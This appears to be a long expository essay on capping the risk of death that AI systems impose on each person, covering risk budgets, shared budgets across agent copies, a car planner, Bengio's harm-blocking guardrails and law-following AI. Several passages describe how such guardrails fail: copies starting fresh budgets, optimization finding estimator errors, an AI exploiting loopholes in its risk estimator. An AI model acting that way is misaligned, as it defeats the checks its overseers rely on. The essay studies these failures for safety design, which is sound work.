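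Once the budget runs out, the AI may do nothing that raises Tom's risk until the next period. If a surgical robot ran out halfway through an operation, stopping could kill the patient. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler make agents reserve part of the budget before they act and return it if they cancel. A robot that reserved enough for the whole operation before making the first cut wouldn't run out midway. Their agents can also ask a human authority for an exception, which the system records separately instead of raising the budget. Tom is the obvious person to ask for an exception to the limit on his own risk.

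The AI has to count each action's risk against Tom's limit before any harm occurs. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler also tested a circuit breaker, which halts the agents once actual losses reach a set limit. When losses were reported late, they reached 2.2 times that limit. A device like this can't protect Tom, because the loss that triggers it would be his death.

Keeping an account of the risk to each person also requires the AI to recognise people. A delivery robot would have to identify the woman on the crossing as the one it passed yesterday, which means tracking everyone it passes. A designer who finds that too intrusive could have the robot assume it passes each pedestrian every day, and accept a stricter limit on the risk from each trip.

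### Equal shares or shares according to need

Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, study how to keep three parts of an AI system (its data, hardware and model) within separate risk limits over T future steps. They want the probability that any part exceeds its limit at any step to be at most δ. The simplest way is to allow each part a failure probability of

> δ / 3T

at each step. If δ is 1% and T is 1,000, each share is one in 300,000. There are 3T shares, so they add up to δ. These allowances belong to parts of a system, but a designer could divide Tom's budget in the same way, giving each of T actions a share of B/T.

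Equal shares are easy to program, and nobody has to predict which actions will matter. But Banerjee and Raju note that equal shares can be inefficient. Suppose nearly all of the household AI's 3.65 million actions are harmless, such as dimming a light, but once a week it helps Tom out of the bath at a risk of one in a million. A year of baths would use about half of a budget of one in 10,000. Yet each action's equal share is one in 36.5 billion, so the AI could never help him out of the bath, and almost all of the budget would go unused.

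Banerjee and Raju also allow different shares for different steps when better information is available. The AI could give more of Tom's budget to baths, but somebody would have to predict what he will need. An AI that drew on the budget for each action as it came might run out in October and leave him without baths until January. The purchasing agents had this problem when a burst of orders emptied their account and even routine purchases had to wait for the next period. To prevent this, a designer could set aside part of Tom's budget for baths. Deciding what he needs means considering benefits, but they would affect only how the AI uses the budget, not its size.

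### Whether past risks should count

Huemer's objections to counting past risks, which he made about jurors and courts, also apply to the AI. If past risks count, it might be allowed to cook Tom's dinner in January but not in December, even if the risk was the same. A large system might have to shut down, like the cautious courts that eventually had to stop convicting people.

A separate risk budget for each person avoids banning the courts. Suppose every conviction has a 0.005% chance of punishing an innocent defendant. A million convictions of different people would then include about 50 mistakes, but each defendant's risk would be only 0.005%. The courts would have to convict the same person about a thousand times for that person's risk to reach 5%. However, a budget for each person doesn't track the 50 mistakes across all defendants, so it can't replace a limit on the total.

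Tom's permissions would still depend on history, which is sometimes reasonable. The international limit on radiation for members of the public covers a whole year, so whether someone may receive another dose depends on how much they have already had that year. But radiation can leave lasting damage, whereas an accident that didn't happen usually leaves none. If the cooker could have exploded on each of 99 occasions but never did, using it again is no more dangerous than using it the first time, so it seems odd for the AI to refuse to cook Tom's dinner because of those earlier risks. Lazar (2016), in *Anton's Game*, raises the question of such sunk costs for people who believe in moral constraints and face the same risky choice repeatedly.

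To keep to an annual limit on Tom's risk, the AI has to remember the risks it has taken or stick to the plan it started with. Otherwise, it could check each morning only that its plans for the next year had at most a one in 10,000 chance of killing him. It could then plan to use the whole allowance that day and take no risks afterwards, and make the same plan again the next morning. After a year of this, there would be about a 3.6% chance that it had killed him.

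### Single acts and whole policies

Testing the whole year's policy at once would also protect Tom, because a policy with a 97% chance of killing him fails at any sensible p. But the AI couldn't tell from the result which of its 3.65 million actions to give up. The result would also depend on how much the designer counts as one policy, since a single day's actions carry a risk of only 1%. And a test of a very long policy leaves out everyone who is born because of it, whereas opening an account for each child at birth protects the child from then on.

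Looking at several actions together works better when they benefit Tom himself. Suppose he needs dialysis three times a week and the AI drives him to hospital. If each return trip has a one-in-a-million risk of killing him, the year's trips use more than his whole budget of one in 10,000, although he would die without them. The drive and the treatment together lower his risk, so they should use none of it. A designer could let the AI combine a risk with a benefit when Tom can't get the benefit without the risk.

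But the AI shouldn't be able to earn credit by saving Tom's life and spend it later on killing him.

### Many copies and many companies

If 1,000 copies of an AI each have a budget of one in 10,000 for Tom's risk of earlier death, together they could expose him to a risk of about 9.5%. An AI that had used up its budget could also start a new copy with a fresh budget. So all the copies need to share one budget. They also need to reserve part of it before they act, because otherwise two copies could both use the last of it at the same moment.

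Mohammadi and Bindschaedler's simulation illustrates how badly separate checks can fail. A price alert prompts all 50 purchasing agents to place orders at once, each small enough to pass its own check. The company exceeds its limit in all 300 runs, reaching 2.4 times the limit on average. With ten agents it stays within the limit, but with 1,000 it reaches 48 times the limit. The shared account holds losses to about half the limit at every number of agents.

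The shared account fails when its risk estimates are wrong. In another test, the same event that set off the buying also made losses harder to recover. The account kept deducting the usual amounts, and actual losses exceeded the limit in 59% of runs while its balance still looked safe. Something similar could happen to Tom if a heatwave made every appliance in his house more dangerous at once and the copies kept using last month's estimates.

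With several companies, it is harder to decide whose actions should count towards the limit. Huemer points out that if everyone's actions count, you might have to give up an action because somebody else took a risk yesterday. But if each company counts only its own actions, ten companies that each have a limit of one in 10,000 may together expose Tom to a risk of nearly one in 1,000. Tom's death would be as bad for him whichever company caused it, so the individualist reasoning favours one limit for all the companies combined. That limit would have to exclude the risk from human drivers, because the average American's risk of dying in a crash is already about 1.1 in 10,000 a year, which would leave no room for any AI to add to it.

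A shared account could also let one company use up Tom's budget in January and keep its competitors' cars off his street until the following year. A regulator could prevent this by giving each of the ten companies a budget of one in 100,000, but an eleventh company could then enter the market only if the others gave up part of their budgets.

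## Building the rule into an AI system

A risk budget is useful only if the AI can estimate how much each action adds to a person's risk. Shah doubted that anyone could write a program to do that, and his first objection concerned the word "person".

### From camera images to people

St. Jules wanted to define people in the usual way, as biological beings with a functioning brain. Shah replied that if the system receives only camera images, a programmer would have to explain "biological" and "brain" in terms of pixels, such as how grey the top-left pixel is.

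Even with a definition, the program would need two functions, which Shah called getAllPeople() and getProbability(event). The first would list everyone the rule protects, and the second would give the probability of any event, such as John Doe dying a day sooner. AIs trained by deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward, don't usually have such functions. Shah expected powerful AIs to act as if they were estimating probabilities, but that doesn't give a programmer a number to compare with p.

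Checking everyone in the world would also be slow. At one millisecond per person, checking 8.2 billion people would take about 95 days, and the AI would have to do this before every action.

St. Jules expected the AI to learn the concepts in training, and thought programmers could also train it to state the probabilities, perhaps in ordinary language. He wondered whether an AI that was bad at estimating probabilities would be clever enough to worry about, but conceded that an AI might estimate well in some areas and still fail catastrophically in a few specific cases.

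St. Jules has turned out to be right about learning the concepts. Nobody who uses a language model in 2026 has to define a person in pixels. *OSGuard* (2026), a safety test for AI systems that operate a computer, includes a guardrail that is just a language model with instructions in English. The model receives the user's request, a proposed plan, and a screenshot or text outline of the screen. The instructions tell it to block plans that could, for example, expose a password or do irreversible damage that the user didn't ask for, but they don't explain what a password looks like.

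St. Jules's rule protects "any particular person", but a self-driving car that recognises a person on the road rarely knows who she is. Suppose the car treats a stranger on the crossing as equally likely to be any of the town's 50,000 residents. Running her over would then give each resident a one-in-50,000 risk of death, which a limit of one in 10,000 would permit. So the rule has to count "the woman on the crossing" as a particular person, even if the car never learns her name.

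The 95 days are easier to deal with. A million processors working at once would cut them to about eight seconds, and the AI can usually avoid checking people one by one. Suppose it is deciding whether to cut power to 100,000 homes for an hour and knows that 40 of them have someone on a ventilator. If it can't tell the other homes apart, it needs only two estimates, one for those 40 homes and one for the rest. For a robot stacking boxes in a locked warehouse, one estimate of expected deaths is enough, since keeping that total below p also keeps each person's risk below p.

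### Telling the AI to do what its user wants

Shah thought St. Jules's reply made the rule unnecessary. Programmers could write the two functions themselves, which is hard, or tell the AI how to fill them in using what it has learned. But Shah argued that an AI that understands English well enough to follow those directions could also follow an instruction to do what its user wants. If he asked someone to manage his paperclip factory, he would expect them to realise that they shouldn't kill anyone.

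The guardrail in *OSGuard* supports Shah here, because it works from ordinary instructions instead of a formula. Its designers could add an instruction not to raise anyone's risk of death by more than one in 10,000, but the model would need the same grasp of English to apply it as it needs for the other instructions.

A user may want somebody dead, or may not care whether they die. O'Keefe argued on the forum that an AI which serves its owner but has no regard for the law will probably find illegal ways to advance the owner's goals. It may also hide them better than a person could, which gives the owner a reason not to look closely. Shah would hold the owner responsible and give the police AI systems of their own. He also doubted that a law-abiding AI would be enough by itself, because the owner could replace it, just as someone whose chauffeur refuses to speed can hire another. St. Jules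 objected that the police mostly act after a crime, which is too late if the crime threatens everyone's survival. Shah answered that the prospect of punishment also deters crime.

O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, address the same problem for governments. They think a government should verify that AI agents will obey the law, even when instructed not to, before entrusting them with its powers. The user giving such an instruction could be an official ordering an illegal killing.

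The rule can also help when the user means well, because the AI may have misunderstood what the user wants. Barrington imagines an AI that proposes to kill millions of innocent people. Its makers might want this if they knew all the facts, or the AI might have gone wrong. Suppose that, before the proposal, they had put the first possibility at one in a million and the second at one in 1,000. After hearing the proposal, they should think the second about a thousand times as likely as the first. A ban on killing therefore improves the AI's behaviour in nearly every case where it changes what the AI does.

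Barrington warns that the ban has to be well drafted. An AI forbidden to kill might make people so miserable that they kill themselves. St. Jules's formula handles this better than most bans, since it compares dates of death regardless of who causes the death. But it doesn't protect people whom the AI makes miserable and who go on living.

### Maximizing a goal under a limit

Once the AI has its estimates, the rule becomes a problem in constrained optimization, which means finding the best option among those that meet certain conditions. Write U(A) for how well action A serves the AI's goal on average, and d_i(A), as before, for the rise in person i's risk. The AI should

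> choose A to maximize U(A)
>
> subject to d_i(A) ≤ p for every person i

The AI system first rules out every action that fails the condition for at least one person, then picks the most useful of the remaining actions, which always include doing nothing.

Suppose an AI has to drive medicine across a city and can choose between three routes. The fastest takes 12 minutes but exposes a crossing guard to a one-in-2,000 risk of death. The next takes 15 minutes, and the highest risk to any one person is one in 20,000. The slowest takes 30 minutes, and the highest risk is one in two million. If p is one in 10,000, the AI takes the 15-minute route. It would choose this route even if the slowest took only a second longer, because under the rule, lowering the risk further below p doesn't make a route preferable.

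A designer could use a penalty instead, and have the AI minimize

> minutes + λ × risk

where λ sets how many minutes of delay are worth accepting to avoid one death. With λ at 100,000, the three routes score about 62, 20 and 30, so the AI again takes the 15-minute route. Above about 300,000 it takes the slowest route, and below about 6,700 it takes the fastest. The penalty rewards extra safety, but it gives way when the goal becomes important enough. If each minute of delay counted twenty times as much, because the medicine was urgent, the AI with λ at 100,000 would endanger the crossing guard.

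As with Huemer's way of weighing risks, a designer can combine the two and apply the penalty only to routes that pass the limit.

### A planner for self-driving cars

Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, built software that does roughly this. During a drive, it repeatedly generates a set of paths the car could take over the next few moments. For each path, it calculates a separate risk for every road user it has detected.

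The risk to a road user is the probability of a collision multiplied by the expected harm, on a scale from 0 to 1. The probability comes from a neural network that predicts where other people will move. The harm is the chance of a serious injury, calculated with a formula fitted to American crash records, and it depends mainly on how much the collision changes the person's speed. If a 1,500-kilogram car hits a stationary 75-kilogram pedestrian at 50 kilometres an hour, the pedestrian's speed changes by about 48 kilometres an hour and the car's by about two. Geisslinger and colleagues deliberately left out age and gender, so the planner can't favour a child over an old man.

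They also include a maximum acceptable risk. The car may choose a path above this limit only if no path below it is available. For example, it may not overtake a cyclist if doing so would exceed the limit, because it could stay behind the bicycle. If every path is above the limit, speed and comfort no longer count, and the car chooses its path only to reduce risk. St. Jules's rule would require inaction at that point, but inaction has no clear meaning for a moving car.

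Below the limit, the planner still weighs risks by adding up the average risk to all road users, the differences between their risks, and the worst injury anyone could suffer. Suppose one path gives two cyclists a risk of 0.10% each, and a second gives one cyclist no risk and the other 0.18%. The second path has the lower average, 0.09%. But if averages and differences have equal weight and everything else is the same, the car takes the first path, because 0.10 + 0 is less than 0.09 + 0.18. The planner can also give less weight, but never zero, to people who cause the danger by breaking traffic rules.

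This cap limits expected injury, calculated as probability times harm, whereas St. Jules's threshold counts only deaths. Under the cap, a one-in-1,000 chance of a collision with a harm of 0.1 counts the same as a one-in-10,000 chance of the worst possible collision. The cap also covers only a few moments at a time, so limiting a cyclist's risk over a year would need an additional risk budget.

Geisslinger and colleagues ran the planner through 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios, some recorded on real roads and others designed to be dangerous. They compared it with a selfish planner that protects only its own car and a standard one that ignores risk. Among the 100 highest risks for each group of road users, those for pedestrians and cyclists were much lower with their planner than with the selfish one, while the risk to the car increased by a smaller amount.

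The injury results were less clear. In the simulated crashes, people outside the car suffered about as much harm with the new planner as with the selfish one. The researchers attribute this to errors in the risk model and the small number of accidents. So the planner succeeded mainly as measured by its own risk estimates. The other road users in the simulation also never reacted to the car, though real drivers would.

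Geisslinger and colleagues don't give a value for the maximum acceptable risk. They think society should agree on one, perhaps starting from how safe human drivers are now.

### Blocking actions that might do harm

A car planner has to deal with one kind of accident. For AI systems that might do almost anything, some researchers want a separate program to estimate how harmful each action is and block the most harmful ones.

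*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) studies a guardrail that rejects any action whose probability of harm is above a threshold. The true probability depends on how the world works, and several theories may fit the evidence but disagree about the danger. The paper compares this situation to a committee of wise people, one of whom has the right theory, though nobody knows which. If the committee uses the most worried member's estimate, it will never underestimate the risk. But then any member can veto any action, so the guardrail also considers how plausible each theory is given the data.

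Suppose an AI has three theories about a new way of running a chemical plant. It gives the first a 90% chance of being true, the second 9.9% and the third 0.1%. The chance of a fatal leak is one in a million on the first theory, one in 100,000 on the second and 10% on the third. The average, weighted by plausibility, is

> 0.9 × 0.000001 + 0.099 × 0.00001 + 0.001 × 0.1 ≈ 0.000102

which is just above a limit of one in 10,000. Nearly all of that comes from a theory the AI thinks is almost certainly false.

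One of the guardrails uses the theory with the highest product of plausibility and harm. Here that is the third theory, so the guardrail uses that theory's risk of 10% and rejects the plan. Another guardrail ranks the theories from most to least plausible. It drops any theory whose plausibility is less than a fraction α of the combined plausibility of that theory and those ranked above it, then uses the highest risk among the theories that remain. With α at 1%, it drops the third theory, so the highest remaining risk is one in 100,000 and the AI may go ahead.

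Bengio and colleagues prove that the first guardrail's estimate eventually stops being too low if the data are independent draws from a fixed source and the AI initially gave the true theory a nonzero probability. The theorem doesn't specify how much data is needed. The second guardrail also works when the source changes over time. With probability at least 1 − δ, its estimate is never too low if α is less than δ times the probability the AI initially gave the true theory. For 95% confidence and an initial probability of one in 1,000, α has to be below one in 20,000. The guardrail would then keep the third theory about the chemical plant and reject the plan.

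The guardrails were tested on a simulated slot machine with ten arms, which explodes if a payout is too high. When α was close to zero, the guardrail rejected almost everything, so the player rarely died but earned very little. The player died often when α was close to one, and the guardrail usually underestimated the danger of arms with a 50% chance of exploding. Even a guardrail given the true risks allowed many deaths at a 10% threshold, since taking a 10% risk on each of 25 turns gives a 93% chance of dying.

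Bengio and colleagues leave the definition of harm open, but they treat it as a single event that either happens or doesn't, so this kind of guardrail doesn't count harm person by person. If the event is "somebody dies", the guardrail is an any-death constraint. To get St. Jules's rule, a designer would have to define a separate event for each person and build the comparison with inaction into each definition.

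In June 2025, Bengio launched LawZero, a nonprofit, to develop a system called Scientist AI. According to Campus Technology's *New Nonprofit to Work Toward Safer, Truthful AI* (2025), the system is meant to estimate how likely another AI's actions are to cause harm and to block those that are too risky. A team led by Bengio set out the mathematics a year later in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026). Its version of the guardrail does compare each answer with doing nothing, and withholds the answer if giving it would raise the log-odds of harm by α or more (a different α from the one above). The log-odds of an event with probability P are ln(P/(1 − P)).

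A limit on log-odds is very different from St. Jules's p. If α is 1, an answer may multiply the odds of harm by up to about 2.7. An answer that raises the probability of harm from 10% to 20% multiplies the odds by 2.25, so it passes. One that raises the probability from one in a billion to one in a million multiplies the odds by about 1,000, so it fails, although it adds far less risk. St. Jules's rule with p at one in 10,000 would reject the first answer and allow the second. The log-odds limit suits disasters that are very unlikely if the AI does nothing, but it would be a poor way to protect a patient already in danger.

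*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* sets a second limit for everything the system does over its whole deployment, and leaves cases where doing nothing is risky for separate analysis. It still doesn't count harmful events per person. Its main result is that, under stated conditions, training is very unlikely to produce a dangerous system. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) explains that to cause serious harm, the system would have to lie in a coordinated way across many answers, and nothing in its training pushes it to do so. LawZero is still building the system. BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* reports that the C$300 million will pay for more researchers and computing power.

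Some rules have no perfect guardrail. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) proves that, for a language model that can produce any text, a guardrail can block everything forbidden and allow everything else only if some algorithm can decide which texts break the rule. No such algorithm exists for some rules, probably including a ban on writing any program that would ever switch off a ventilator, because no algorithm can predict what every possible program will eventually do. A guardrail that blocked all such programs would also have to block infinitely many harmless ones. But the proof does not show how often a guardrail makes mistakes in practice, and a rule that depends only on whether an estimate is above p avoids the problem, provided that the AI can calculate the estimate.

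### Measuring very small risks

The estimate still has to be right, and that is hard to check when p is tiny. Suppose engineers repeat an action n times and nobody dies. They can rule out a risk of r or more at 95% confidence if

> (1 − r)^n ≤ 0.05

which means that n has to be about 3/r. For a risk of one in 10,000, they need about 30,000 trials without a death. For one in a million, they need about three million, or about 4.7 million if one person dies along the way. If each trial is an hour's drive, a thousand cars driving day and night would take about four months. The engineers might have to start again whenever the software changed.

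The engineers can avoid endangering anyone by running the trials in a simulation. But Barrington points out that a simulation never models everything that matters in the real world, so some behaviour that looks safe in it will turn out to be dangerous.

Three million trials without a death wouldn't show that each person's risk is low. Suppose an AI gives a new painkiller to three million people, and one in 1,000 of them has an undetected condition that makes their risk of dying from it one in 2,000. The drug is safe for everyone else. The average risk is one in two million, which is below a limit of one in a million, and there is a 22% chance that nobody dies. But each of the 3,000 people with the condition faces a risk 500 times the limit.

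Detecting a small risk takes far more people when some of them may die anyway. The 3/r rule works for car crashes because investigators can usually tell what killed the victim. With the painkiller, they may have to compare death rates between people who take it and people who don't. If 0.1% of people die each year without it, random variation would hide an increase of one in a million unless each group had about 5.4 billion people, which is more than the world's population for the two groups together.

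So for very small risks, the AI has to rely on a model of how the harm would happen, and the model may be wrong. Suppose the model puts the risk of a fatal leak at one in a billion, but there is a 1% chance that the model has missed something and the real risk is one in 1,000. The AI should then put the risk at about

> 0.01 × 0.001 = 0.00001

or one in 100,000, which is 10,000 times what the model predicted. A language model that answers "one in a billion" may be even less reliable. To check whether its one-in-a-million forecasts were about right, somebody would have to collect millions of them and count how many came true.

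An AI that searches for the best permitted action also tends to find errors in its risk estimates. Suppose it considers 1,000 plans, ten of which exceed the limit, and has an independent 10% chance of missing the danger in each of those ten. The chance that at least one dangerous plan gets through is then 65%. If the AI chose at random among the plans that passed, it would pick a dangerous one only about 0.1% of the time. But if the dangerous plans are also the most useful, it will pick one whenever one gets through. Bengio and colleagues also raise, as an open problem, the worry that an AI might learn to exploit loopholes in the program that estimates its risks.

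A designer can allow for such errors by setting the limit for estimated risk well below p, though this forbids a larger number of harmless actions. It would also help if the program that estimates the risks gained nothing when the plan goes ahead.

### Rules written in words

Many rules for AI systems don't use these numbers. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) argue for designing AI agents to obey human laws. They expect agents to do computer work as well as human experts, and people already use computers to commit crimes. In *The Law-Following AI Framework*, Hernandez Delgado (2025) questions the technical side of the plan and identifies its main innovation as giving AI agents legal duties without giving them all the rights of a person.

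In a comment on *Law-Following AI 1*, O'Keefe explains that he wants an AI to follow a defined set of rules, and that following all laws seems both hard and unnecessary. The set could include manslaughter law as it stands, with words like "gross" and "reasonable" left in. Unlike St. Jules's formula, that law could treat the ambulance driver and the parcel delivery differently.

O'Keefe suggested on the forum that, for standards only a jury can settle, a capable AI could estimate the chance that a jury would find its actions reasonable, as lawyers do. But St. Jules's original limit of 0.0001 on the chance of breaking any law would forbid anything with a 2% chance of looking reckless to a jury. A lawyer who advised against everything with a 2% chance of losing in court would lose clients. So a threshold on the chance of breaking the law would have to be much looser than one on the chance of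 killing someone. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, still describe the technology only as "plausibly desirable".

Anthropic published its constitution for Claude on 21 January 2026. *Evaluating the New Constitution* (Shany, 2026) distinguishes the constitution's hard constraints from the considerations that Claude should weigh. The hard constraints are mainly for flagrant cases, so Anthropic leaves uncertain cases largely to Claude's judgement about harm.

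An action with a one-in-5,000 chance of killing one person is therefore far from triggering the constraint on killing most of humanity. Claude would have to weigh the risk against the benefits, whereas St. Jules's rule, with p set at one in 10,000, would forbid the action.

The difference matters more for an action with a 1% chance of killing most of humanity. St. Jules's rule forbids this at any p below 1%. But the hard constraint may not apply, because 1% is hardly "quite likely", and the decision would then rest on Claude's judgement about how bad the outcome would be. Claude should firmly reject the action, but a fixed limit is supposed to make that kind of judgement unnecessary.

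Anthropic wrote the constitution for its general-access models, and some of its specialised models don't fully fit that constitution. A regulator could estimate the threshold p that Claude applies in practice by giving it the same request many times, varying the stated risk of death from one in 100 to one in a million, and recording the risk at which it starts to refuse.
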